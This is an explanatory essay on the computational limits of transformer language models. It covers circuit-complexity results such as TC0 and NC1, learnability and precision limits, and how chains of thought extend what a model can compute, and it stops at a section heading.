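# The computational and physical limits of language models, and what they imply about whether a model can pursue ends

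## How a language model computes, and what kinds of limit it can have

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Chatbots, coding assistants, and systems that browse the web or run programs for a user are built around such a function. Almost all of them use the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

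This function has a fixed number of layers and of parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It can take in a limited amount of text at once, and processing each token takes time and energy. People have argued from limits like these that a language model cannot pursue an end in the world, or at least not one that requires a long or difficult course of action. Whether such an argument works depends a good deal on whether the limit applies to the function or to the larger system that engineers build around it, and on what kind of limit it is. A task might be called "impossible" because no function of this kind could do it, because nobody knows how to train one that could, or just because it would cost too much money.

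### From text to the next token

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". A program first splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 37,000 entries in Vaswani and colleagues' English–German system. The model then looks up each token's embedding in a learned table. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers (512 in their base model). The model adds a second vector to each embedding to encode the token's position, so that later steps can use word order.

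The vectors then go through a stack of layers. The number of layers is the model's depth. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately.

Attention begins by multiplying every position's vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. A query works like a search term, a key like the label on a folder, and a value like the folder's contents. With the queries of all positions stacked as the rows of a matrix Q, and likewise the keys in K and the values in V, the formula is

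Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, which gives one score for each pair of positions. d_k is the length of a key (64 in the original model), and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results in its row. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Multiplying by V then gives each position a weighted average of the values. If the query at "is" matches the key at "France", most of the weighted average at "is" comes from the value at "France".

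For each token, a language model sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero, so the token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel (eight in the original transformer), and each head has its own matrices.

The feed-forward network applies the same formula at every position:

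FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The feed-forward network multiplies the 512 numbers by a matrix to get 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get 512 again. Without the zeroing step, the two multiplications would be equivalent to one. At these sizes a feed-forward network has about two million parameters, compared with one million for an attention part. Both parts add their output to the vector they received, so each layer adjusts what earlier layers computed instead of replacing it.

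After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. This completes one forward pass. Within a layer, the hardware can process all positions at once. Vaswani and colleagues wanted this because older recurrent networks had to process a text of n tokens in n successive steps, which made training slow. An attention layer needs the same small number of successive steps for any n. The drawback is that a forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, the model's depth, however long or hard the text is.

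(Not every current language model is a pure transformer. Those in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) mix attention layers with recurrent ones, so a proof about transformers does not automatically carry over to them.)

A forward pass yields probabilities for the next token, and a decoding rule picks either the most probable token or a random draw from the probabilities. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the forward pass is deterministic. Only the draw introduces chance, and a fixed random seed makes the draw repeatable. The text determines any hidden state carried from one pass to the next. Programs keep intermediate results to save work, but they could recompute all of them from the tokens.

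### The model, the run and the system

A model's parameters, depth, precision and context window are fixed once training ends, and even a long conversation does not change them. Precision is the number of bits that store each number inside the model, and the context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in during one forward pass. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, therefore treat a trained transformer as a fixed function T that maps strings of N tokens, where N is the context window, to probability distributions over the next token.

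The model may write ten tokens or a hundred thousand, and a program may start it many times, keep its output in files, and feed parts of those files back in. So the phrase "a language model" can refer to at least three things. The bare model is T, which does one forward pass. A run is the token loop from a prompt to a stop. It often includes a chain of thought, which consists of intermediate tokens that the model writes and reads back before it answers. An agent system is the model in a loop with external memory, tools, and a context manager, which decides what text goes into the window at each step.

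Whether a language model can multiply two twenty-digit numbers is a different question for the bare model, a run of the model, and an agent system. The bare model has to produce each digit of the answer straight away, with no working. A run can write out the steps of long multiplication, which allows far more successive computation. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens goes through a million layers one after another. An agent system can pass the two numbers to a calculator.

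Someone who proves a limit on a single forward pass has therefore shown nothing yet about the run or the system. The reverse mistake is just as easy. Cui and colleagues remark that if the context manager can execute Python programs, the whole system can carry out any computation that a program can, whatever T is. In such a case the credit belongs to Python, and the system's power is no evidence about the model's. (It may still be the fact that matters, if the worry is about what the system will do.)

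### Four kinds of limit

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. If a kind of model cannot solve parity under any setting of its parameters, it has an expressive limit. Showing this requires a proof, because the claim covers every possible setting, including those that training would never reach. A single setting that works disproves the claim, even if someone chose the parameters by hand.

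Such proofs concern idealised transformers, and their conclusions can depend on the idealisation. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do. Three of the seven predict that transformers will fail at majority, the task of deciding whether ones outnumber zeros, and four do not. The three assume that each attention head picks out particular tokens and cannot average over the whole input. Real attention does average, and small transformers that the team trained on strings of 8 to 32 bits solved majority on strings of 256 bits.

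Even when suitable parameters exist, training may never find them, which is a failure of learnability. Parity is again the standard example. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025) cites a proof by Chiang and Cholak that a transformer of the kind used for classifying strings can compute parity, and adds that successful training has so far needed carefully staged curricula. When Altabaa and colleagues trained ordinary four-layer transformers on parity, the networks could not fit even their own training examples. Hahn and Rofin offer one explanation. Flipping any single bit of the input flips the answer, and a network that computes a function this sensitive to its input is equally sensitive to changes in its parameters. The good settings therefore occupy small, isolated regions, which training is likely to miss because it adjusts parameters in small steps that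 reduce error. Similarly, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) quotes de Luca and Fountoulakis, who showed that parameters for simulating graph algorithms exist and then found it hard to reach them by training.

A learnability claim always depends on the training method, so different data or a better curriculum may overturn it without a new architecture. A failed experiment doesn't by itself show whether the model can't express a solution or training didn't find one. Several theories had predicted the trouble with parity from limits on what the networks can express. But the networks failed even on their training examples, so Altabaa and colleagues attributed the failure to optimisation. If they are right, those theories predicted the failure correctly but were wrong about its cause.

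A resource limit is a limit set only by cost. The attention formula, for example, needs a score for every pair of positions, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples that part of the work. At 256,000 tokens, one head in one layer computes about 33 billion scores, counting only pairs of a token with itself or an earlier token. People can pay for that. For a text a thousand times longer, the same head would need a million times as many scores, and at some length nobody will pay. That length depends on the price of chips and electricity, and on the methods available for approximating the formula, so a resource limit should be stated with numbers and a date.

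Physical limits do not change. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a signal between two chips 30 metres apart takes at least 100 nanoseconds, however much is spent on the hardware. How much a physical limit constrains a real machine depends on how close the machine already is to it, so a limit that today's hardware misses by a factor of a million has no practical effect yet.

### Growing inputs and a single machine

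Most proofs about expressive limits concern inputs that grow without bound. They typically show that for every model of some fixed size, there is an input length beyond which the model fails. The proof may not establish what that length is, so it does not necessarily show that a particular model will fail at any length it will encounter.

Theorists state results this way because the question becomes trivial at a fixed length. As Altabaa and colleagues note, a large enough model can solve any task on inputs of limited size by memorising a lookup table. A table of the right answers for all strings of 20 bits has about a million rows, which a computer can easily store. For 256 bits it has about 10⁷⁷ rows, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. The larger table exists in the sense that matters for expressivity, but no one could build it. Asking whether one model of fixed size could handle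 every length rules out lookup tables and tests whether the architecture suits the structure of the task.

*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) addresses the objection that in practice one can always name a maximum length. It replies that the practical maximum keeps rising, citing a model with a window of 128,000 tokens, and that some of the theoretical difficulties seem to appear on short strings too, citing an experiment in which transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 bits. Later evidence that the obstacle to learning parity is training weakens the second example. The first point seems to me only partly sound, because there is still a maximum at any given time, and one has to check whether it has reached the length at which a given result applies.

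One such check concerns numerical precision. Strobl and colleagues report an argument by Merrill and Sabharwal that with a fixed number of bits, attention cannot spread evenly over a long enough text, because each of n tokens would get a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero for large n. Many theorists therefore assume that precision grows in proportion to the logarithm of n. The argument is correct, but in the common 16-bit half-precision format, the weights round to zero only at about 33 million tokens. That is more than a hundred times the window of 256,000 tokens that Kolaitis and Sengupta give as typical of a large model, so this problem does not arise for a model with that window.

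Ordinary computers raise the same issue. The standard model of general computing power is the Turing machine, an imaginary device with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape to write on. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a computer program can, given unlimited time and memory. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has 128 billion bits, and so at most 2 to the power of 128 billion states. Strictly, that makes it a finite-state machine, a device that moves by rule among a fixed set of states. A finite-state machine cannot check whether the brackets match in a text of arbitrary length, because brackets can be nested more deeply than its fixed number of states can track.

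That is true of the laptop but not useful to its owner. If the laptop had counted a billion opening brackets every second since the Big Bang, the count would still take up fewer than 90 bits. Describing the laptop as a general computer is useful, because it lets the owner predict what happens when somebody writes a new program or installs more memory. In the comments on *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?* (Noosphere89, 2025), both sides of a disagreement were right because they were answering different questions. One commenter insisted that a machine with a finite tape is not Turing-complete. The reply was that the definition concerns whether the same program would still work if memory, time and reliability could grow indefinitely.

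The same dispute arises over language models. Schuurmans (2023) observes in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that any deterministic language model that reads strings of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton (a finite-state machine). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a window of 256,000 tokens can hold 10 to the power of 1,280,000 different texts, so we learn about as little from knowing that the model is finite as we did for the laptop.

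A language model differs from a laptop in one way that affects how to read claims that transformers are Turing-complete. A laptop's owner can add memory without changing the program, but a model's window and precision are part of the function T, so enlarging either produces a different model. Cui and colleagues compare this with electronic circuits, each of which accepts inputs of only one length. A set of circuits, one for each length, may together handle all inputs, but no single circuit in the set is a general computer. Similarly, a proof that lets the window grow with the input applies to a family of models. For a proof to apply to one deployed model, the part that grows must be outside T, such as a file that the system can read and write.

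## What a model can compute in producing a single token

Complexity theorists compare the forward pass to a Boolean circuit to work out what a model with a fixed number of layers cannot compute. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which takes in zeros and ones and outputs a single zero or one.

### Circuits of fixed depth

An AND gate outputs one if all its inputs are ones, an OR gate outputs one if any of them is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A majority gate outputs one if more than half of its inputs are ones. A circuit's size is the number of its gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. If all the gates at each stage work at once, size corresponds to the hardware needed and depth to the running time.

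Solving a problem such as parity takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. A problem belongs to AC0 if some family solves it with AND, OR and NOT gates, a depth that stays constant as n grows, and a size that grows no faster than some power of n. The definition of TC0 is the same except that it also allows majority gates. The two classes sit at the bottom of a chain:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ logarithmic space ⊆ polynomial time

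In NC1, circuit depth can grow in proportion to log n, but each gate can have at most two inputs. Logarithmic space contains the problems a program can solve with working memory proportional to log n, which is enough to store a few counters and positions in the input. Polynomial time contains the problems a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of n.

The first inclusion is strict because majority lies outside AC0. Nobody has proved that any later inclusion is strict. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is even an open question whether TC0 equals polynomial time, though theorists believe the higher classes are far more powerful. The chain also assumes uniformity, which means that one simple program can write out the circuit for any input length n. Without uniformity, a circuit family could have a different answer wired in for every length, and the classes would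 include problems that no program can solve.

AC0 circuits provably cannot compute parity, but TC0 circuits can do so easily because they also have majority gates. Padding a majority gate with constant inputs turns it into a test for "at least k ones". The number of ones is exactly three if "at least three" is true and "at least four" is false. A circuit can therefore test for exactly one, three, five and so on, all at once, and a final OR gate outputs one if any test succeeds. A longer string takes more gates, roughly two per bit, but no more depth.

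Multiplication is also in TC0. Long multiplication of two n-bit numbers needs only AND gates to produce each row, and circuits with majority gates can add the n shifted rows at constant depth. So circuit theory doesn't rule out a bare model multiplying two twenty-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps.

### Turning a forward pass into a circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a TC0 circuit family can reproduce any transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided that the transformer's precision grows no faster than log n, where n is the input length. Their construction relies mainly on a lookup table made of gates. A function of b bits has 2ᵇ possible inputs, and each input has its own AND gate, which outputs one only on that input. For each output bit, an OR gate combines the AND gates of all the inputs for which that bit should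 be one. With NOT gates at the start, the circuit has depth three for any function.

The catch is the size, which is about 2ᵇ. But if b is c log₂ n for some constant c, then 2ᵇ is nᶜ, a power of n, which the definition of TC0 allows. This is why the proof limits the precision: if the vector at each position takes up c log₂ n bits, a table can replace any calculation on one vector or on a pair of them. Merrill and Sabharwal build each layer of the transformer in five stages:

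1. Tables compute the attention weight, before normalisation, for every pair of positions at once (depth 3).
2. An addition circuit sums these weights for each position, which gives the number that softmax divides by (depth a).
3. Tables divide each weight by its sum and multiply the result by the vector it belongs to (depth 3).
4. A second addition circuit sums the weighted vectors (depth a).
5. A table applies the feed-forward network at each position (depth 3).

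A layer therefore has depth 9 + 2a, and the embedding step adds 3, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)L. With 100 layers, the depth is 903 + 200a. Because the formula does not include the length of the text, a longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

Only the additions need majority gates, because each one combines n numbers, which together have too many bits for a table of acceptable size. Even a table that counts as acceptable can be enormous. A vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each has 131,072 bits, so its table would have about 10³⁹⁴⁵⁷ rows. The construction is therefore impractical for simulating a real model, and shows only how the circuit's depth and size grow.

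Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, reach a weaker conclusion by a shorter route. A program can compute a vector in the last layer with nested loops over the positions, and whenever it needs a value from the layer below, it can compute that value afresh instead of storing it. It then has to remember little more than its loop counters, and a counter that runs up to n takes log₂ n bits. So the forward pass fits into logarithmic space. (It would take absurdly long, because the number of layers ends up in the exponent of the running time.)

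The result depends on the precision. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a forward pass can solve only problems in AC0 if the number of bits per number stays constant as the text grows. The running total in a long sum then has a fixed set of possible values. Rounded addition also preserves order, so adding the same number to two totals never reverses which is larger. Adding the same number repeatedly therefore moves the total in one direction until it stops, so it cannot keep alternating between one value for "odd" and another for "even". In 16-bit half precision, for instance, a running count of ones stops at 2,048 because 2,049 rounds back to 2,048.

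Real models have constant precision, but the point at which a count stops rising depends on where the hardware rounds. Chips often keep running sums in 32 bits, where the count stops at about 16.8 million, and then round the finished sum to 16 bits. Constant precision also hides the differences between kinds of transformer, which is another reason theorists mostly assume logarithmic precision.

With logarithmic precision the class is TC0, but Merrill and Sabharwal's proof assumes that a long sum is rounded only once, at the end, whereas real hardware rounds after each addition. Li and colleagues proved the TC0 result with rounding at every step for fixed-point numbers, but left it open for floating-point numbers, which models use. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) showed that softmax transformers stay in TC0 even with far more precision, when the number of bits grows as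 a power of n.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the transformer's limitation comes from the same design that makes it fast. This design lets hardware process all positions at once, but it also keeps the transformer within TC0, a class of problems that can be solved in constant time with enough processors. They conjecture that any architecture equally easy to parallelise will have similar limits, though they call this speculative.

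### Five cups

Suppose five cups, labelled A to E, stand in a row, and a text lists a long series of swaps, such as "swap the first and the third". A person can work out the final order by applying one swap at a time, remembering only the current order, which is one of 120 possibilities. A transformer that must answer immediately receives the whole list at once and has a fixed number of layers to process it.

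A machine with enough processors can work faster than one swap at a time. Two neighbouring swaps combine into a single rearrangement, and the machine can combine all the neighbouring pairs in the list at once. A list of 1,000 swaps shrinks to 500 rearrangements, then to 250, and after ten rounds to one. For a list of n swaps, the number of rounds grows as log n, which puts the problem in NC1. Putting it in TC0 would require a method whose number of rounds does not grow with n.

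Most theorists believe that no such method exists, because of a theorem that Barrington proved in 1986. He showed how to translate any problem in NC1 into a list of rearrangements of five objects, so that the answer is "yes" exactly if the list puts the objects back in their original order. The translation itself needs only an AC0 circuit. A TC0 circuit for the cups would therefore solve every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. (Barrington's lists contain arbitrary rearrangements, but any rearrangement of five objects takes at most four swaps.)

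So the claim that a transformer of fixed depth cannot track five cups through lists of every length rests on the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1, which nobody is close to proving. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) reports that the best lower bounds for TC0 circuits show that certain problems need slightly more than n wires, while simulating one attention layer takes at least n² wires.

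Fewer cups make an easier problem. With two cups, the final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd, so this is just parity. With three cups the order of the swaps starts to matter. Swapping the first two positions and then the last two turns ABC into BCA, but the opposite order gives CAB. Even so, TC0 circuits can handle three or four cups, because the group of rearrangements breaks up into stages that each need only counting. For five cups no such breakdown exists. (In the language of algebra, the group is not solvable.)

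Li and colleagues trained small transformers on both kinds of task. On sums modulo 7, which are in TC0, shallow networks did well at moderate lengths without writing out intermediate steps. On composing rearrangements of five objects, networks that answered directly mostly scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five numbers. This held even when they were trained to predict the correct running result at every position. These results fit the theory, but the failure could also come from training, as it seems to with parity.

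### Who is John's grandmother?

A different line of work avoids conjectures by counting how much information can reach the position where the model has to answer. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of n people ("the mother of John is Helen"), then the mothers of those women ("the mother of Helen is Eve"), and then asks for John's grandmother. Peng and colleagues proved that a single transformer layer cannot answer such questions reliably once

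n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

where H is the number of attention heads, d the dimension of each head and p the precision in bits.

The proof involves three people. Grace has the first list, Faye has the second, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen, but Faye doesn't know that Helen is the name that matters, so she has to send her whole list. There are nⁿ possible lists, so identifying hers takes n log₂ n bits. In a transformer layer, the part of the prompt that holds Faye's list contributes only sums to the position of the question. For each head, it contributes d numbers to the weighted average and one more to the total weight, which comes to H(d + 1)p bits across all heads.

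For a layer with 64 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit precision, H(d + 1)p is 132,096, and the inequality holds for about 10,000 names or more. The guaranteed error rate is tiny just above that point, but with 20,000 names the layer must get at least 18% of questions wrong, averaged over all possible lists. At six tokens a sentence, that prompt would have about 240,000 tokens, which fits in a 256,000-token context window.

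This bound applies at lengths that people use, but only to models with one layer, and language models have dozens. The argument fails with a second layer, because the first layer can move "Helen" to the position of the question and the second can look up Helen's mother. The limit comes from the number of times information has to move, so it isn't specific to composition. Peng and colleagues point out that their proof also covers a plain lookup such as "where was Einstein born?", if the answer has to appear at the last token. A one-layer model has to search the prompt from the last token before that token's vector contains the name.

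For models with many layers, Peng and colleagues again rely on conjectures. One problem they consider is derivability, the problem of deciding whether any chain of permitted steps leads from a set of starting points to a set of goals. A transformer of fixed depth cannot solve this for all lengths unless logarithmic space is as powerful as its nondeterministic version, in which a program may guess the next step, and few theorists think it is. The result matters for planning, which often has this form, but the obstacle appears only for chains longer than about log n steps.

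The paper's treatment of arithmetic is less convincing. It describes multi-digit multiplication as a case of circuit evaluation, which means computing the output of any circuit given in the prompt and is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. But multiplication needs only one fixed family of circuits, and a constant-depth version exists, so this theorem would not explain why a model multiplies badly in one pass.

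Chen and colleagues found the first limit for transformers with several layers that needs no conjecture. Their task is a chain of L functions, where each step takes the result of the previous one together with a piece of the query. The prompt gives the functions in reverse, starting with the one to apply last. Since a token can draw only on earlier tokens, the positions that describe the last function cannot make use of any intermediate result. Chen and colleagues proved that a transformer with L layers fails at a chain of L functions whenever

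H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is the length of the prompt and L is very small compared with n (at most roughly log log n). A transformer with L + 1 layers can do the task with very modest dimensions. So one extra layer can do what would otherwise require a width that grows as a power of n.

The exponent makes the condition very hard to meet. For the same 64 heads, dimension 128 and 16 bits, the left side is 131,072, or 2¹⁷. With one layer the exponent is 1/16, so n has to be at least 2²⁷², or about 7.6 × 10⁸¹, more than the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. With two layers n has to be about 10¹³¹⁰. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, Kurtulush (2026) calculated a one followed by more than 10³⁴ zeros in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*. For a prompt of 256,000 tokens, the theorem excludes only those one-layer models where heads times dimension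 times bits is at most 2.2, such as a model with a single head that holds one two-bit number.

Peng and colleagues' argument, on a closely related task, already applies to a one-layer model at about 10,000 names, so 10⁸² doesn't mark the length at which such a model starts to fail. The two figures differ by more than 70 orders of magnitude because the general proof is so loose. Peng and colleagues explain that proofs of this kind also tend to overestimate the machine, since Faye and Grace may encode their messages however they like, while an attention head can send only a weighted average. A real model could fail long before any of these bounds applies.

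### Depth and the length of a task

If the usual conjectures are true, a transformer needs more layers as a task whose steps depend on one another gets longer. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a depth proportional to log n is enough for two important problems. One is recognising regular languages, the patterns that a finite-state machine can check, which includes tracking the cups. The other is graph connectivity, which means determining whether a path of links joins two points. Under the same conjectures, no fixed depth is enough for either. In the paper's experiments, the depth that transformers needed to learn regular languages closely matched the theory.

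The number of rounds needed to track swaps by combining neighbours grows only logarithmically, from ten for 1,000 swaps to 18 for 256,000. If each round took four layers (a made-up figure, for illustration), 72 layers would be enough for 256,000 swaps, and a model with 100 layers could in principle track about 33 million. So even if TC0 and NC1 differ, a deep model may be able to track the cups through any list of swaps that fits in its window, though training might not find the parameters to do so.

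Combining neighbours works for the cups because any sequence of swaps, however long, is equivalent to one of 120 rearrangements. Other tasks have no such summary. Li and colleagues also tested iterated squaring, which repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed modulus. When the modulus is a large number whose factors are secret, cryptographers believe that no amount of parallel hardware can compute the result much faster than doing the squarings one at a time. For a task like that, depth would have to grow roughly in proportion to the number of squarings, so a hundred layers would be too few for a long sequence.

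Like most proofs about growing inputs, these theorems do not give the length at which a particular model fails. Finding out what a given model can do in one pass requires testing it.

### Answers without written steps

Kurtulush ran such a test on three open models. He told them to answer directly and cut off their output after 32 tokens (64 for MATH), so they had almost no room to write out their working. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 800 questions from each benchmark.

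| Model | Layers | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13.8 | 4.7 | 68.8 | 82.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 23.1 | 16.8 | 74.1 | 90.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 64 | 39.9 | 31.9 | 82.0 | 94.5 |

GSM8K consists of school word problems that take two to eight steps, and MATH consists of harder mathematics problems. MMLU and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests, mostly of knowledge. The same models scored between 63% and 94% on the two mathematics benchmarks when they could write out their reasoning, but writing it out made little difference on the other two.

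Kurtulush links this pattern to complexity classes, labelling GSM8K and MATH "P-complete" (as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time) and the multiple-choice tests "TC0". These labels are questionable. A complexity class describes how difficulty grows with the length of the input, so it doesn't apply to a fixed set of questions with at most eight steps. When Kurtulush had another language model classify the individual questions, it agreed poorly with his more detailed labels (a kappa of 0.29, against a target of at least 0.7). He also warns that the models may have scored highly on the multiple-choice tests because they had seen questions from them in training.

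Better evidence comes from comparisons within a benchmark. When models answered without written working, their accuracy fell steadily as questions required more successive steps. We would expect this if the models lacked enough serial computation, though questions with more steps may also be harder in other ways. The larger Qwen model did better than the smaller one, but it has more parameters as well as more layers, so we can't attribute the difference to depth alone.

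All three models date from 2024 and are far behind the best models of 2026, so their scores are at best a rough lower bound on what current models can do without writing out intermediate steps. The newest models are also harder to test this way, because many produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and limiting the length of the visible answer does not prevent this. Kurtulush excluded such models for that reason.

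His results show how far the proved limits are from the observed ones. Qwen-2.5-32B has 64 layers and got 60% of the GSM8K questions wrong, although none takes more than about eight steps. No theorem about fixed depth comes close to ruling out eight steps in 64 layers. Each step may use many layers, or training may never have taught the model to chain the steps internally. Either way, a deeper or better-trained model could score higher without contradicting any theorem.

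## What a model can compute by writing out intermediate steps

Within a forward pass, a layer can use what earlier layers computed at the same token or at previous ones, but not what later layers computed. To compute further with the last layer's result, the model has to write a token, which enters the first layer in the next pass.

Each written token can therefore extend the longest sequence of dependent operations by a full stack of layers. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers has 131,072. Later passes can also read the vectors computed at earlier tokens, but a vector from layer 40 can feed only layer 41 and above.

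Writing out intermediate steps adds serial computation only if the tokens carry results. If a model writes a row of dots before it answers, a single forward pass could process all the dots at once because they are known in advance. The dots therefore add room for parallel computation but no serial steps. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that chains of dots stay within TC0 at any polynomial length. When they trained transformers on parity, dots helped much less than writing out the running parity after each bit, even when the dots far outnumbered the input bits.

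### Chain length and computing power

Theorists classify chains of thought by how their length grows with n, the length of the input. A chain of logarithmic length doesn't let a model compute anything outside TC0, according to results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect for softmax attention and logarithmic precision. For an input of 256,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 18. If the chain consists of 18 zeros and ones, there are about 262,000 possible chains, and a circuit can test them all at once. For each candidate, it checks at every position whether the model would have written that token after the ones before it. The candidate already contains the earlier tokens, so all the checks can run in parallel. Exactly one candidate passes, and the circuit outputs the answer from that one. A larger vocabulary increases the number of candidates, but only to a higher power of n.

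In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) had proved a looser bound, logarithmic space, on what chains of logarithmic length can compute, and found no concrete problem that such chains would help solve. They showed that a chain whose length is proportional to the input length n is enough to recognize every regular language, which a forward pass of fixed depth cannot do unless TC0 equals NC1. About n² tokens are enough to decide whether a path of one-way links leads from one point to another, a common form of planning problem.

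There are also proven upper limits on what a chain can compute. For an input of length n, an ordinary computer can simulate a chain of t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps, because each new token attends to all earlier ones. A chain whose length grows linearly with n therefore can't solve problems that take an ordinary computer much more than n² steps. If the length can grow as any fixed power of n, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

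For the positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal assume averaging hard attention, in which each head divides all its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens. They also modify the standard design so that a token cannot attend to itself and layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size, can act on a selected part of a vector. The upper bounds hold with or without these changes.

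Li and colleagues proved that a model with only constant precision can use T tokens to solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, since it can write down the gates' values one after another. But the model's vectors have to lengthen in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input.

A model with no limit on the length of its chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine. For years the proofs covered only hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to softmax attention, provided the attention scores can depend on the distance between tokens.

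| Chain length | What a run can solve | Attention | Precision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in TC0 | Softmax | Logarithmic | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, and nothing needing much more than n² steps | Averaging hard | Logarithmic | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Any power of n | Exactly polynomial time | Averaging hard | Logarithmic | Merrill and Sabharwal |
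| T tokens | Anything a circuit of T gates solves | Softmax | Constant, with longer vectors | Li and colleagues |
| Unbounded | Anything a Turing machine solves | Softmax | Logarithmic | Jiang and colleagues |

A real model has fixed precision and a fixed context window, so the last row does not apply to it directly. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) restates earlier proofs in a more useful form, showing how to construct a transformer that simulates a Turing machine up to a given running time and tape length.

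Sufficiently longer chains always let models solve more problems. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable chain length r of at least the input length n, chains of length r^1.01 solve some problem that chains of length proportional to r cannot. If both lengths solved the same problems, padding the inputs with meaningless symbols would extend this equality to longer and longer chains, eventually contradicting a classical theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. The proof doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, but it also doesn't identify a useful problem that requires the longer chains.

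### Simulating a Turing machine

At each step, a Turing machine reads the symbol in the tape cell under its head. Given that symbol and the machine's current state, its rules determine what to write, which state to enter, and which way to move the head. The transformer records these three things in one token per step. It can't erase anything, so the text never contains the current tape, but the tape's contents can be worked out from the recorded steps.

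To write the next token, the model needs the symbol under the head. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how it finds it:

1. It adds up all past moves to get the head's position.
2. It finds the last earlier step at which the head was at that position.
3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

Suppose the head started at cell 0 and moved right, right, left, right, left. It is now at cell 1. It was last there at step 4, so the cell holds the symbol written at that step. If the head had never visited the cell, the symbol would come from the original input. The latest token gives the machine's state, and the feed-forward network looks up the rule.

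The first two steps are hard because attention computes averages, not sums. A head that attends equally to i tokens returns the sum of the moves, p, divided by i, so cell 3 appears as 0.3 after ten steps and 0.1 after thirty. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with their layer-norm hash. The model also computes 1/i, forms the vector (p/i, 1/i, −p/i, −1/i), and rescales it to length one. The rescaling cancels i, so cell 3 always becomes (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22). The dot product of two such vectors is one only if the cells are the same, so attention can find earlier visits to the same cell.

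The proof needs precision to grow because, in this encoding, the dot product between neighboring cells gets closer to one further along the tape. For cells 3 and 4 it is 0.997. For cells 7 and 8 it is 0.99985, which 16-bit half precision rounds to one. Even with 32 bits, cells 64 and 65 are indistinguishable. This encoding would fail on ordinary hardware after a short stretch of tape, but others avoid the problem, as Li and colleagues' result for constant precision shows. The context window also limits the number of steps. A window of 256,000 tokens can hold the record of at most 256,000 steps, and a longer computation needs memory outside the window.

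Tracking the five cups is much simpler. After each swap, the model writes a token for the current order of the cups, which is one of 120. The next order depends only on that token and the next swap in the list. There are ten possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case. A list of 1,000 swaps takes 1,000 such tokens, and the number of layers can stay the same however long the list is. In Li and colleagues' experiments, writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy on rearrangements of five objects and on iterated squaring, with the largest gains in shallow networks.

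### How long the chain has to be

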